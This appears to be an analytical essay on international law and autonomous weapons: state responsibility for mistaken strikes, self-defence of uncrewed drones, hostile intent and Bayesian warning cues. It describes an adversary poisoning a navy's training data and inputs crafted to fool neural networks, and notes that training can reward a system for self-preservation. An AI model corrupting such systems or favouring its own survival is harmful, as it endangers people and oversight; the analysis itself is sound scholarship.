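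Under strict liability, A has wronged B. Under objective reasonableness, A may have committed no wrong if it took reasonable precautions and the vehicles' error is equivalent to an honest and reasonable mistake. The word "honest" fits awkwardly because the vehicles hold no beliefs. Presumably it refers to the government's belief that the fleet was fit to deploy. A's responsibility would then depend mostly on an opinion officials may have formed about the weapon years earlier, and hardly at all on what happened between the two ships.

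Deeks puts the burden on A to show that it acted reasonably. This seems right, because A has the training data and test records, while B has only the wrecks. But international law has no uniform rules on the burden of proof, and a court might disagree. Even if A succeeds, it may have to pay for the damage, though lawyers dispute this. Deeks also expects a reasonable state to switch off the fleet after such an error and retest it thoroughly.

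She thinks A would probably fail the abundance-of-caution standard, because rigorous testing and a very high confidence threshold should have prevented the error. Taken to its limit, this reasoning turns her standard into strict liability, since any failure would prove that the tests had been too weak. It would be fairer to judge A by what its tests covered. Foreign warships in innocent passage are common in a territorial sea, so a navy that never tested for them has little excuse.

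Even routine legal reviews have no settled standard for how well a weapon must perform. In a 2015 report for SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, Vincent Boulanin noted that a weapon may recognise a lawful target 30, 80 or 100 per cent of the time in tests. He thought reviewers could only decide case by case which rate was good enough.

IHL adds little in this case. Warships are military objectives, so A does not violate IHL if it reasonably believed that the fleet would attack only such targets. If the vehicles had sunk a ferry, the legal effect of the mistake would be less clear, which Pacholska attributes to gaps in IHL that are older than military AI.

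### A weapon that an enemy has corrupted

In the second case, State B poisons A's training data for its fleet, secretly altering the data so that the vehicles will detect threats where there are none. B knows that the vehicles may fire on harmless objects, though it doesn't necessarily want them to. The vehicles misidentify a cruise ship from neighbouring State C, with 1,000 passengers, as a naval vessel about to attack, and launch missiles at the ship and at a naval operations centre on C's territory.

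Deeks argues that A's responsibility depends a good deal on when B interfered. If B poisoned the data before A tested the vehicles, A is probably responsible, because a reasonable state would have protected its data and found the problem in testing. If B hacked the vehicles after testing and A had reasonable security, A can argue that it met the standard of care, and it can also plead force majeure.

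Force majeure excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to meet its obligations. A state can't use this excuse if its own conduct contributed to the situation or if it accepted the risk. A would argue that it had taken every reasonable precaution and that B had put the fleet beyond A's control. Critics would answer that anyone who deploys such weapons knows that rivals will try to hack them. The critics have the stronger argument unless B used a technique that nobody could have expected.

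Force majeure matters most under strict liability. Deeks doesn't work through that standard here, but A's strikes on C would presumably be a breach however good A's security was, and force majeure would be A's main way to avoid responsibility. Under objective reasonableness, a state that took all reasonable precautions has committed no breach, so it hardly needs the plea. Under abundance of caution, Deeks thinks A would probably be responsible unless it had a very high level of cybersecurity and faced an adversary whose skill no reasonable state would have foreseen.

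A might also say that B coerced it, which would make B responsible for the harm to C. Deeks leaves open whether a state can be coerced without knowing it. She finds coercion a poor fit in any case, because forcing an AI system to act against its programming looks more like hijacking the fleet. Few lawyers would call the poisoning itself a use of force. But if B could foresee that missiles would follow, the argument that it caused an unlawful use of force against C is stronger. Otherwise B has probably only intervened unlawfully in A's affairs. It has arguably also violated IHL, since it did nothing to keep the corrupted fleet from attacking civilians.

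C has lost a passenger ship and may be preparing to hit back at A. If C believes A's explanation, it does not need to use force in self-defence. Deeks therefore says A would need to contact C immediately and perhaps give it forensic data on the vehicles and the poisoning.

### The two fleets again

In the encounter between the two fleets, A's vehicles fired warning shots near the source of the jamming, and B's vehicles sank A's. Deeks first asks whether either system, working exactly as trained, would plainly violate the law on resort to force. She thinks A's would not, if other states share the US Navy's view that warning shots are not a use of force. She is less sure about B's, which fires back at anything that shoots near it, because no human life is at risk.

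She then asks whether each state made reasonable choices in training its vehicles. A may have been wrong to let jamming trigger shots, because jamming isn't very threatening, and wrong not to require a milder warning first. The US Department of Homeland Security lets its officers fire warning shots to stop a vessel only after other signals have failed. B's reaction is easier to defend, since its vehicles were in international waters and underwater shots might reasonably be taken for a hostile act.

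Both states could plead force majeure by arguing that they did not foresee the meeting. Deeks thinks the plea might have worked in 2015, when such an encounter would have been very rare. Now that navies increasingly use underwater vehicles, she considers an encounter "eminently foreseeable". She concludes that both states acted unreasonably, because each should have expected its vehicles to meet another uncrewed system and escalate. Their unreasonableness is easier to establish under the abundance-of-caution standard. States following that standard would have tested their vehicles extensively against adversarial systems and raised the threshold at which the vehicles respond to others.

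Strict liability, which she does not apply to this case, would probably distribute the blame differently. B's missiles were lawful only if A had launched an armed attack. Shots that hit nothing are hardly grave enough to be one in the International Court of Justice's view, and in the American view they were not force at all. B alone would then be responsible, although A's training was arguably worse. This favours a standard that examines design, because engineers on either side could have prevented the sinking.

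Navies keep their firing rules secret, so neither state could have tested its vehicles against the other's real rules, and a stand-in built in-house will mostly do what the navy's own engineers thought of. This is a practical objection to blaming both states, but a navy can make its vehicles slower to shoot when they meet something unfamiliar without knowing a rival's rules.

### Necessity and proportionality

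A state that is right about the attack, or excusably wrong, must still show that its response was necessary and proportionate. Necessity means that the state had no reasonable alternative to force. Roscini explains that a state need not have tried negotiation or sanctions first if it could reasonably expect them to fail. While an attack is still going on, lawyers nearly always presume that negotiation and sanctions would fail.

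Proportionality limits how much force a state may use once some force is necessary. On one view, the response should roughly match the attack in scale. Roscini and most scholars instead judge it against the aim of stopping the attack, because a victim may need more force than the attacker used. Scale still serves as evidence that a response has become punishment. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court found it disproportionate to destroy two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft after a mine had damaged one American warship and killed nobody. A response's duration, geographical reach, targets, weapons and total damage all count. Necessity and proportionality apply throughout the fighting, so a lawful response can become unlawful.

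Roscini doubts that programmers can turn these requirements into code. A speed limit is a number, but "reasonably available" and "excessive" depend on context, and software that can detect an object doesn't understand such concepts. Proportionality also means weighing unlike things, such as the need to repel an attack and the harm done by repelling it, though he accepts that a simple comparison of scale would be easier to program. Training data are scarce because armed attacks since 1945 have been relatively few and varied. Systems also raise false alarms. He cites Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants, which reportedly got 10 per cent of cases wrong in testing.

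He also thinks that human experience and empathy can produce better judgements than statistics, and cites the example of a Soviet submarine in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Leys gives the details in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*. American warships were dropping practice depth charges to force the submarine, B-59, to surface. Its officers had nuclear torpedoes and had been out of contact with their command for two days, in temperatures of up to 45 degrees. Vasili Arkhipov, the second-in-command, refused to agree to a launch because he did not believe that the Americans were attacking.

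Roscini wonders whether an AI system would have been as cautious. But the submarine's commander had been ready to fire, and the crew of the *Vincennes* did fire, so people have a mixed record under this kind of stress. Leys himself argues that autonomous weapons could improve compliance with the law in a crisis, given the right rules.

Roscini finds AI more promising as an adviser. It could forecast whether measures short of force would work, or estimate how likely an attack is to recur, much as some American courts use software to predict reoffending. It could also suggest targets and predict civilian casualties and environmental damage. Because a state must use the information reasonably available to it, tools that provide more information would raise the standard of care. Roscini warns, however, that officials short of time may simply approve whatever the system recommends. He therefore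 wants the system to at least give its grounds for a prediction, not just a figure such as a 90 per cent chance of attack. If the system makes the decision itself, a person must be able to interrupt it when a peaceful alternative becomes available or when the Security Council takes effective measures, which suspend the right of self-defence.

A warship's close-in gun avoids most of these difficulties. Shooting down an incoming missile is plainly necessary and usually destroys little besides the missile, so nobody has to program a judgement about how much force to use. Kleczkowska considers such interception indisputably legal. She asks people to build compliance with both bodies of law into any autonomous weapon, and to test it in a realistic environment so that they learn how it behaves and what the risks are. Whoever activates it must be well trained, know its limits and be able to foresee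 what might happen at that place and time, though not exactly what will. She thinks compliance is assured only in the situations the programmers anticipated.

She says little about mistakes. Writing about weapons that strike first, she suggests that only a fatal mistake, or an unforeseen collapse of the system that supplies the weapon's data, could excuse the state. She doesn't specify how careful the state must have been beforehand, and Deeks's checks are an attempt to fill that gap.

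### What a state would have to show

Existing law already requires a state that claims self-defence for its system to show several things:

1. **An attack.** An armed attack was under way or, for those who accept anticipatory self-defence, imminent. If there was none, the state would have to show that its mistake was honest and reasonable on the information available at the time, and even then it is unsettled whether the mistake excuses it.
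2. **No reasonable alternative.** Peaceful means were unavailable or likely to fail. Roscini would also generally expect a demand that the attacker stop, unless a demand was clearly pointless.
3. **A limited response.** The force as a whole, including its targets and its duration, went no further than stopping the attack required.
4. **Compliance with IHL.** The system attacked only military objectives and avoided excessive civilian harm. A party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, must also have reviewed the weapon's legality beforehand.

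Deeks, Kleczkowska and Roscini would ask for further evidence, much of it about decisions that people made before the system fired:

5. **Training and testing.** The data were adequate, and the tests were realistic and included encounters with other uncrewed systems. On Deeks's stricter view, the system also reached a very high level of confidence and faced a simulated adversary.
6. **Security.** The state protected the data and software against tampering, tried to hack the system itself, and gave it a way to disable itself if somebody interfered.
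7. **Activation.** A trained operator who understood the weapon's limits switched it on in circumstances that suited it.
8. **Interruption.** If the system could decide to use force by itself, a person could still stop it.
9. **Conduct afterwards.** The state told the victim at once what had gone wrong, offered evidence, and took the system out of service until it had tested it again.

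## May an uncrewed system use force to protect itself?

State A's underwater vehicles fired on State B's, which returned fire and sank them. Deeks was unsure that this response was lawful, because A's shots had put no human life at risk. The same doubt arises whenever somebody attacks an armed drone or an uncrewed boat. A captain who fires on an attacker can usually say he was protecting his crew, but a government whose machine fires to save itself needs another justification. It will probably look for one in its rules of engagement, which were mostly written with crews in mind.

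### Intent as visible conduct

A ship's crew cannot directly observe an approaching pilot's intent, so rules of engagement define hostility by what the other side does. The Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted copy of the American Standing Rules of Engagement, an instruction from June 2005. The rules define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has designated. Force that directly hinders American forces in their mission also counts. Hostile intent is the "threat of imminent use of force" against the same people and property, or a threat of force to hinder the mission.

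A unit commander always has the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or hostile intent. The intent must be "demonstrated", so the other side must have done something to reveal it. Personnel at any level may judge whether force is imminent from the facts they know at the time, and "imminent" need not mean immediate. If time allows, they should warn the other force and give it a chance to withdraw. Any force they use must be proportionate and must end when the hostile conduct does.

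No list of actions could define hostile intent in every case, and the instruction doesn't give one. Under the instruction, though, forces should consider several things before they shoot at something in the air, including whether they have misidentified it, whether it is a civilian aircraft, and whether its crew is defecting, lost, in distress or no longer in control. They must also consider whether it is an aircraft or a drone, but the published text doesn't make clear whether being a drone counts for or against shooting. Several of the other factors are reasons to spare a crew, so a drone presumably gets less benefit of the doubt.

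### Hostile intent in Afghanistan

*When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) examines how American, French, German and British soldiers applied these ideas in Afghanistan. It draws on each country's laws and regulations and on more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and outside observers such as journalists and UN investigators. A Harvard project carried out some of the interviews in 2012, and Gaston conducted the rest between 2014 and 2016.

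The Americans and the Europeans used the terms "hostile act" and "hostile intent" differently. For American troops, either one triggers the right of self-defence. France, Germany and Britain base a soldier's self-defence on domestic criminal law and limit it to direct attacks that are under way or about to happen. Their troops needed a separate rule of engagement to fire at a less immediate threat, such as a man laying a mine, and their lawyers count such fire as offensive force. Commanders can withhold that rule, and in Afghanistan they often did. A British commander gave land units standing permission to use it from May 2009.

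Most of the soldiers told Gaston that they had nearly always fired their weapons in self-defence or because of perceived hostile intent. One American lawyer said that his team took at least one or two calls a day on the subject. The signs of hostile intent could be very slight. A British journalist watched American troops shoot a man for carrying a yellow jerry can across a river, because insurgents made bombs from such cans. He was unarmed and had no bomb-making materials. Soldiers shot other civilians for running away during night raids, because they saw flight as a tactical manoeuvre. One former senior American commander argued that a woman who shone a light at troops breaking into her home was showing hostile intent, since she was illuminating them for the enemy.

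Interviews can't establish how often soldiers made such mistakes, but Gaston also cites a US Defense Department study that found mistaken perceptions of hostile intent to be a leading cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. She also found that some European soldiers held back for fear of prosecution at home, and that their narrow rules made it harder to protect civilians. She wants European governments to give their troops clearer authority to act against indirect threats, and she wants limits on what the Americans count as imminent.

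Her findings suggest that programming "hostile intent" into a weapon would be risky. A system trained on soldiers' past decisions might well learn to treat yellow jerry cans as dangerous.

Gaston also describes how the idea spread from infantry patrols to air strikes. American aircraft could fire in defence of any American or partner troops within the large area they covered. In June 2017, American forces in Syria attacked an Iranian armed drone and a Syrian fighter jet. There were still people on the ground to defend, and American forces justified the strikes by citing hostile intent, the need to protect American trainers and allied rebels, or both.

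### When there is no crew

Lin (2016) writes in *Drones and the Standing Rules of Engagement Regarding Self-Defense* that if an anti-aircraft battery's targeting radar locks on to a crewed American aircraft, the pilot may have the right to destroy the radar. He asks whether the remote operator of an armed drone, which has nobody aboard to defend, would have the same authority, and says he has no opinion.

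The wording of the American rules favours the operator, since it covers attacks on designated property and a single aircraft can count as a unit. The rules also provide for the defence of satellites, which rarely have anyone aboard. Any commander who controls a satellite may move it, turn it or switch it off to protect it. Forces may also use force against an attacker, preferably with local, temporary and reversible effects, but should avoid creating debris or escalating the conflict. These satellite rules are probably the closest existing model for a machine that protects itself, and they put evasion and reversible measures well ahead of destruction.

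The rules give the right of unit self-defence to a commander, but it is less clear what that right consists of when the unit has no crew. In *Unit Self-Defence*, Henderson and Cavanagh, two Royal Australian Air Force officers writing in a personal capacity, argue that the term has no independent legal basis. In their view, it combines a limited authority to exercise the state's own right of self-defence, the ordinary criminal-law right to protect oneself or another person, and an order to use force when certain triggers are present. With nobody aboard or nearby to protect, the criminal-law right does not apply. The order remains, but an order can't make unlawful force lawful. That leaves the state's right under Article 51, and it is disputed how grave an attack must be for that right to apply.

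In *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, Corn (2016), a US Army lawyer, rejects the view that soldiers bring a natural right of self-preservation into military operations. He argues that they act in a public capacity, so below the level of national self-defence their authority to use force should follow the domestic and human rights law that governs agents of the state. If he is right, replacing a soldier with a machine does not remove that authority, because it always belonged to the state. The authority would also be limited, since agents of the state generally may not kill somebody just to save property.

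Corn accepts that an attack on a navy ship is normally an attack on the nation. One of his reasons is the amount of force it takes to affect a ship. That reasoning applies poorly to a small uncrewed boat, which a fishing net might disable.

### Is a machine worth a life?

Even if the state has a right to defend its machine, any force it uses must be necessary and proportionate. Heather Roff, whose argument Leys discusses, holds that a state defending itself with autonomous weapons can never do so proportionately. Because the weapons can't die, she argues, the state will be slower to stop fighting than if its soldiers were at risk. Leys replies that Roff counts every foreseeable harm of a wider war, whereas lawyers compare the force and damage on each side.

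Leys does accept a smaller point of hers, that if two drones fight far from any people, the only damage is to property. He infers that existing law may require a machine to hold its fire when an attack threatens only the machine and returning fire would endanger people. He acknowledges that experts may disagree. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* assumes, without explaining why, that an attack on property alone can be an armed attack.

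His inference seems right for a cheap drone facing a human attacker, but defending an uncrewed system may also protect people. If an uncrewed boat carries the radar that warns a crewed convoy of missiles, shooting to protect the boat may also protect the convoy's crew. The objection is also weaker when the attacker is uncrewed, as it was when the two fleets met.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin sees the absence of a crew as an advantage of autonomous weapons. He argues that a robot need not preserve itself, so it can hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. A robot at the Afghan river could have let the man with the jerry can come closer, since only the robot would have been at risk. But a robot will hold its fire only if its designers build in that restraint. A navy has good reason to let an expensive uncrewed ship shoot early, and training that rewards a system for staying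 on station also rewards it for not being sunk.

### Absorbing the first blow

Leys would make this restraint a rule for swarms, which are groups of networked drones that can lose some members and carry on. A swarm would have to absorb the first strike before firing back, unless waiting endangered human life. In his example, a missile battery's radar locks on to a swarm patrolling a disputed border. The swarm calculates that an incoming missile will destroy between 5 and 10 per cent of its drones. It may take evasive action, but may not fire on the missile or its launch site until the missile has detonated.

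A swarm that follows this rule can't start a war by firing to pre-empt an attack that was never coming. An investigator would have real damage to examine and would depend less on the software's prediction, and the swarm could fit its response to what it had actually lost. The delay also gives people more time to intervene. The swarm may lose a few drones by waiting, but Leys considers this a small drawback. Drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that a government can hardly ignore the dramatic deaths of its soldiers, but that losing a few drones doesn't commit it to respond in the same way. The rule would also have prevented fighting between the two fleets, because B's vehicles would have had no loss to respond to.

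An opponent who knows that the swarm won't fire first can exploit that rule. It can send boats ever closer to learn how the drones manoeuvre and communicate. It can also try to capture a drone, possibly without striking it. Iran once claimed to have forced down a stealthy American reconnaissance drone inside its territory, and the American response was muted, according to CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems’ Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics*. The Albanian outlet 24 Orë's *CENTCOM* (2026) reports that American forces fired on and seized a sea drone approaching the carrier *Abraham Lincoln*.

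This objection is weaker when attacks are repeated, since the rule lets a swarm fire back once it has been hit. It is much stronger when the target is a single expensive vessel that may not survive the first hit, or when an opponent can destroy most of a swarm at once. It is also strong in cases of capture, but people can deal with capture without letting the machine shoot. Under the Department of Defense's standing rules, a commander who finds foreigners recovering American government property at sea should inform them by radio who owns it, ask them to stop and insist on its return. If they use force to disrupt an American recovery, this counts as a hostile act, and the commander may respond proportionately. The procedure requires a crewed ship nearby, which the owner of a distant drone may not have. Designers could reduce the loss by having a captured vehicle erase its data or disable itself.

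A swarm could also follow Leys's rule without its owner announcing it. That would make the rule harder to exploit, but the rule wouldn't reassure a rival that didn't know about it.

### The drone near the *Abraham Lincoln*

On 3 February 2026, an American F-35C fighter from the *Abraham Lincoln* shot down an Iranian Shahed-139 drone over the Arabian Sea. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said the carrier was about 500 miles from Iran (Associated Press, 2026). It said the drone had "aggressively approached" the ship with "unclear intent" and kept coming despite "de-escalatory measures". *Iranian Shahed drone shot down by US F-35 amid escalating Iran-US tensions* (Mishra, 2026) reports that a Central Command spokesman called the shot self-defence, to protect the carrier and the personnel aboard. Iran confirmed the loss but described the mission as routine, lawful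 and in international waters, according to *F-35C schiesst iranische Drohne ab* (2026), published by the Swiss aviation site Fliegerweb.

"Unclear intent" is an odd phrase in a claim of self-defence, because the American rules require demonstrated hostile intent. Central Command may have thought that the drone's approach and failure to turn away were enough to demonstrate it. The Shahed-139 can potentially attack as well as carry out surveillance, and a carrier holds thousands of people. The same behaviour would have justified much less force if the drone had been approaching an empty patrol boat. A navy that limits self-defence to immediate attacks might have needed separate authority to fire.

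Suppose instead that the drone had carried an air-to-air missile and fired it at the F-35 to protect itself. If Iran's account is true, Iran was entitled to fly the drone where it did, and the jet was the attacker. Iran could then have claimed to be defending state property, but it would have risked killing a pilot to save a replaceable machine. On Leys's reasoning, the drone should probably not have fired, even if that meant it would be destroyed.

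The downing came while Washington was warning of possible military action to get Iran to negotiate (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Within hours, Iranian boats threatened to board an American-flagged tanker, but the encounter ended peacefully when an American destroyer arrived. By December, Scripps News was running *F-16 goes down over Strait of Hormuz* (2026) under the heading "Iran War". This doesn't show that the downing helped cause the war, but the incident is weak evidence that shooting down drones is harmless.

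### Do drone losses escalate less?

If governments care less about losing a drone than about losing a pilot, letting a drone be destroyed endangers peace less than having it shoot back. CSIS, a Washington think tank, put four scenarios to current and former operators and policymakers. Most first said they would treat crewed and uncrewed aircraft alike, which is official American policy, but they drew distinctions as the discussion went on. They generally agreed that using a drone was less risky and sent a less provocative signal. They also largely agreed that a naval commander would be more willing to shoot down an approaching drone than a crewed aircraft. Drones are hard to warn off because their remote pilots may not see a show of force or feel threatened by it.

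The study also cites border incidents between Israel and Syria, India and Pakistan, and the two Koreas to support the view that drones escalate less. Leys adds an example from June 2019, when Iran shot down an American drone and President Trump suggested it was a mistake by a "loose and stupid" commander.

The main counterexample in the CSIS study began on 10 February 2018, when Israel shot down an Iranian drone in its airspace. Israel said the drone was armed and on its way to attack. Israeli jets then struck the Syrian air base it had taken off from. Syria fired at the eight returning jets and brought down an F-16, whose two pilots ejected safely, and Israel attacked twelve more targets. CSIS concludes that an incident with a drone can quickly grow into one with crewed aircraft and bases. But Israel escalated because the drone had entered its airspace and because it thought that shooting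 it down would not deter Iran from sending another. Iran was not avenging the loss of its drone. The case shows that using a drone can be dangerous, but it is compatible with the view that losing one matters less.

The evidence mostly favours that view, but it consists of expert opinion and selected incidents. Losses of crewed aircraft don't always lead to escalation either. American and Soviet aircraft fired on one another many times during the Cold War, sometimes fatally, and their governments retaliated locally or not at all. Governments also send drones on missions for which they wouldn't risk a pilot, so each loss may be less dangerous, but incidents become more frequent. CSIS asks what an adversary would conclude if the United States let attacks on its drones go unanswered, which is the problem of probing on a larger scale.

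A more lenient rule for drones also requires each side to know whether anybody is aboard. CSIS considers this fairly easy at present, but militaries are exploring aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. An officer who meets one may have to decide whether to fire without knowing if the shot would kill anyone.

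## Can intent be read from a system's design and behaviour before it fires?

The same officer also has to judge what the approaching aircraft is for. From a distance he can see roughly what kind of machine it is and how it is moving, and he may know what its owner has said about it. All of this is evidence of intent, but the owner controls most of it.

### Weapons that can only defend

In 1978 the American political scientist Robert Jervis asked whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. He was writing about the security dilemma, in which a state that arms only to protect itself frightens its neighbours, who arm in response, leaving everyone less safe. Jervis argued that the dilemma is milder when defending is easier than attacking, and almost disappears when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. A peaceful state can then protect itself without alarming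 anyone, and can recognise other peaceful states by the weapons they buy. It also gets some warning of an attack, because an aggressor must first build offensive weapons, which usually takes time and is hard to hide.

The offence-defence balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, is a separate matter. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) gives the usual rule of thumb for land war, that an invader needs about three times as many troops as the defender. Jervis considered the world most dangerous when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, because even a peaceful state has reason to strike first. He thought Europe before 1914 came close to this.

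Jervis counts a weapon as purely defensive if it can keep an enemy out of the state's territory but can't enter the enemy's, as with fortifications. Diplomats at the disarmament talks between the world wars tried to apply a similar distinction to whole arsenals and mostly failed. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought it depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. Sir John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, answered that some weapons are clearly offensive or clearly defensive even if nobody can draw an exact line between the two. Jervis largely agreed with Simon, but he accepted that his test can fail in some contexts. In 1973, for example, Egypt used air defences, which look about as defensive as weapons can, to cover its army's attack on Israel.

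The design of a fixed anti-missile gun comes close to showing defensive intent. A gun on a concrete base beside an airfield can't move, has a short range, and fires only at objects already flying towards it. The Egyptian example still applies, because a state with well-protected airfields may feel freer to bomb its neighbour's. The same gun on a warship is harder to classify, since it goes wherever the ship goes. An observer can still predict fairly well what it will shoot at, but can't infer from this that the ship's mission is peaceful.

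### The same drone after an update

The role of a software-defined drone depends mainly on the programs it carries, so an observer can't predict even that much. The same armed aircraft can escort a convoy one day and hunt air-defence radars the next, with no change on the outside. Older drones also changed roles, but more slowly. According to a CSIS study of drones and escalation, the large American ones began as surveillance aircraft and gradually took on strikes as well. CSIS considers the combination sensible for planning and procurement, but warns that it may complicate signalling. A government that sees one of these drones approaching can't easily tell whether it is there for surveillance or a strike.

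Jervis's early warning depended on the years it takes to build a fleet, but a software update may take minutes. A government that counts a rival's drones learns how much harm they could do but little about what they are for. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS reaches the related conclusion that the Pentagon should treat the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Inspectors could learn more from the code than from counting airframes, but a navy has strong reasons to refuse them access.

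The problem is at least as bad under water. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, expect that autonomy could allow uncrewed vehicles to shadow or attack submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Jervis classed such submarines as defensive, because their missiles are of little use against other submarines and serve mainly to retaliate, and he considered the forces that hunt them threatening. A vehicle trailing a missile submarine could be recording its sound or waiting for an order to sink it, and its course would look the same either way.

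In cyberspace, defenders sometimes have to behave like attackers. Lohn notes that governments break into rivals' networks to get warning of attacks, and sometimes to stop one before it starts. A rival who discovers such an intrusion can't easily tell it from preparation for sabotage. Lohn also examines 48 propositions about cyber conflict that Jervis collected with two colleagues, including that offence and defence are similar and that signalling intent is problematic. He concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer on whether AI will favour attack or defence.

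### What American policy counts as local defence

American policy exempts supervised weapons from review by senior officials if they are "intended to be used" for local defence. Unlike Jervis's test, this Department of Defense exemption depends on the owner's plans and not on what the weapon can do. "Local" is also a loose term, since a weapon may count as defending a base through a network even if it isn't located there.

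The department recognises that software can change a weapon's character. An approved system needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or the countermeasures its designers expect from an adversary change so much that it falls outside the original approval. This is a sensible safeguard against a defensive system gradually becoming an offensive one. But American officials decide whether a change is large enough to need a review, and a foreign navy watching the same boat leave harbour won't know that one took place.

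These rules may be about to change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update by 3 September and a review every year after that. In late July, Just Security described the update as pending, and no revised text seems to have come out since. Congress may also add its own rules. A Senate panel has approved some on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

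Annual review makes sense for the engineers, but it makes the label "local defence" less dependable for a neighbour trying to judge American intentions, because the label may cover something different next year. Secrecy makes those intentions even harder to judge. NDTV reports that the Pentagon approved its revised targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and that the only edition now public dates from 2018. The new edition includes a warning that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A foreign planner who hears about the new edition but can't read it will probably assume the worst.

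### How much a warning cue proves

If design reveals little, the officer has to rely on behaviour. Suppose that one in every 100 approaches to his ship is an attack, and that a good warning cue, such as flying straight at the ship and ignoring radio calls, appears in 95 per cent of attacks and 5 per cent of harmless approaches. An aircraft showing the cue then has only about a 16 per cent chance of being an attacker, because in 10,000 approaches the cue would appear in 95 attacks and 495 harmless approaches.

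1. 100 of the approaches are attacks, and 95 of these show the cue.
2. The other 9,900 are harmless, and 495 of these show the cue.
3. The cue therefore appears 590 times, and 95 of those are attacks: 95 ÷ 590 ≈ 16 per cent.

This follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The cue is still valuable, because its presence raises the chance of an attack from 1 per cent to 16 per cent and its absence lowers it to about one in 1,900. But harmless approaches are so common that even a small false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct ones.

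The starting figure, called the base rate, matters as much as the cue. If half of all approaches were attacks, as might be true in the middle of a naval battle, the same cue would mean a 95 per cent chance of attack. An autonomous weapon that takes its base rate from wartime data will overestimate the threat from ordinary traffic once the fighting stops, even if its sensors work perfectly. Its designers also have few real attacks from which to estimate the base rate or the cue's reliability.

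A second cue of the same quality would raise the chance of an attack from 16 to 78 per cent if it were independent of the first. But cues often share a cause. A survey drone that has lost its radio link will neither answer a call nor obey an order to turn away. A system that treats these as two independent cues may estimate the chance of an attack at nearly 80 per cent, although both result from the lost link.

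### When is it worth firing?

Whether 16 per cent is enough depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let C_false be the cost of firing on a harmless approach, and C_miss the cost of failing to stop an attack. If the chance of an attack is p, firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Firing becomes the cheaper choice once p exceeds the threshold

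p* = C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

The table gives invented costs for three encounters. In each, the cue has appeared and the chance of an attack is 16 per cent.

| Encounter | C_false | C_miss | Threshold p* | Cheaper choice at 16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An uncrewed drone approaches a crewed ship | 1 | 20 | 5% | Fire |
| A crewed aircraft approaches a crewed ship | 20 | 20 | 50% | Hold fire |
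| A crewed aircraft approaches an uncrewed boat | 20 | 1 | 95% | Hold fire |

The formula is consistent with the view that a machine should take more risk with itself than a crewed ship would. It also applies to an aircraft that may or may not have a pilot. If half the aircraft of that type carry a pilot, C_false averages 10.5 and a crewed ship's threshold for firing is 34 per cent. The officer should then hold fire at 16 per cent, although he would have fired at a drone at that level.

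There are serious objections to putting such a formula into a weapon. Somebody has to choose the costs, and a government that cares little about foreign lives will get a low threshold for firing. The choice with the lower expected cost may also be illegal. In the first row, a ship that always fires on the cue will destroy 495 harmless drones for every 95 attackers, which means the chance of an attack is about 16 per cent each time it fires. An owner who accepts that figure can hardly claim to believe that an attack is under way. A state that accepts the test of honest and reasonable mistake would therefore need a higher threshold than cost alone suggests, at least when the target is not an incoming weapon.

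How much a state loses from a wrong decision also depends on what it expects the other side to do. If State A's vehicles are known to fire early, State B loses more by waiting, so B's C_miss rises and its threshold for firing falls. A then has the same reason to lower its own threshold. This can happen even if neither navy wants a fight, and it is close to what Jervis feared when attack has the advantage.

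The formula also leaves out the options between firing and doing nothing, such as turning away, sending a warning or waiting another half-minute. Waiting is worthwhile if the next observation could change the decision and the ship can still stop an attack afterwards. Designing a ship that can only fire or not fire makes it more dangerous than the limits of its sensors require.

### Mimicry

The calculation so far assumes that attackers don't change their behaviour to hide the cue. But an attacker can learn that a ship responds to a straight approach and radio silence, and send a drone that follows a curved course and answers every call. The table shows what happens as attackers become better at hiding the cue, with the same base rate and the same 5 per cent of false alarms.

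| Attacks that show the cue | Chance of attack if the cue appears | Chance of attack if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 16% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 1% | 1% |

In the bottom row, attackers behave exactly like innocent visitors, so the chance of attack is 1 per cent whether or not the cue appears. A ship that keeps firing on visitors that show the cue will still hit some attackers, but no larger a share of them than if it chose its targets at random.

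An opponent can also make harmless objects look hostile. Decoys do this to use up a defender's ammunition, and a government might do it to provoke a shot at something harmless, so that the side that fired appears to be the aggressor. If half of all harmless approaches showed the cue, an approach that showed it would have less than a 2 per cent chance of being an attack.

An opponent may be able to fool the software that interprets the drone's behaviour without changing that behaviour. Horowitz and colleagues explain that specially constructed data can make a deep neural network misidentify an object with high confidence. Training on such examples helped somewhat, but there was no known solution when they wrote in 2019. Older systems that follow hand-written rules are more predictable, but they do badly in situations that nobody foresaw. An opponent can also work out their rules by probing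 them. For the same reason, a navy has to be careful about testing its vehicles where others can watch.

Some cues are much harder to avoid than others. An attacker can easily answer the radio, but its missile has to fly at the target. The unavoidable cues tend to come last. This explains much of the difference between the close-in gun and a system designed to destroy the launcher before it fires. The gun can wait for a late cue because it only has to hit the missile. The other system has to rely on earlier cues, which are easier to fake.

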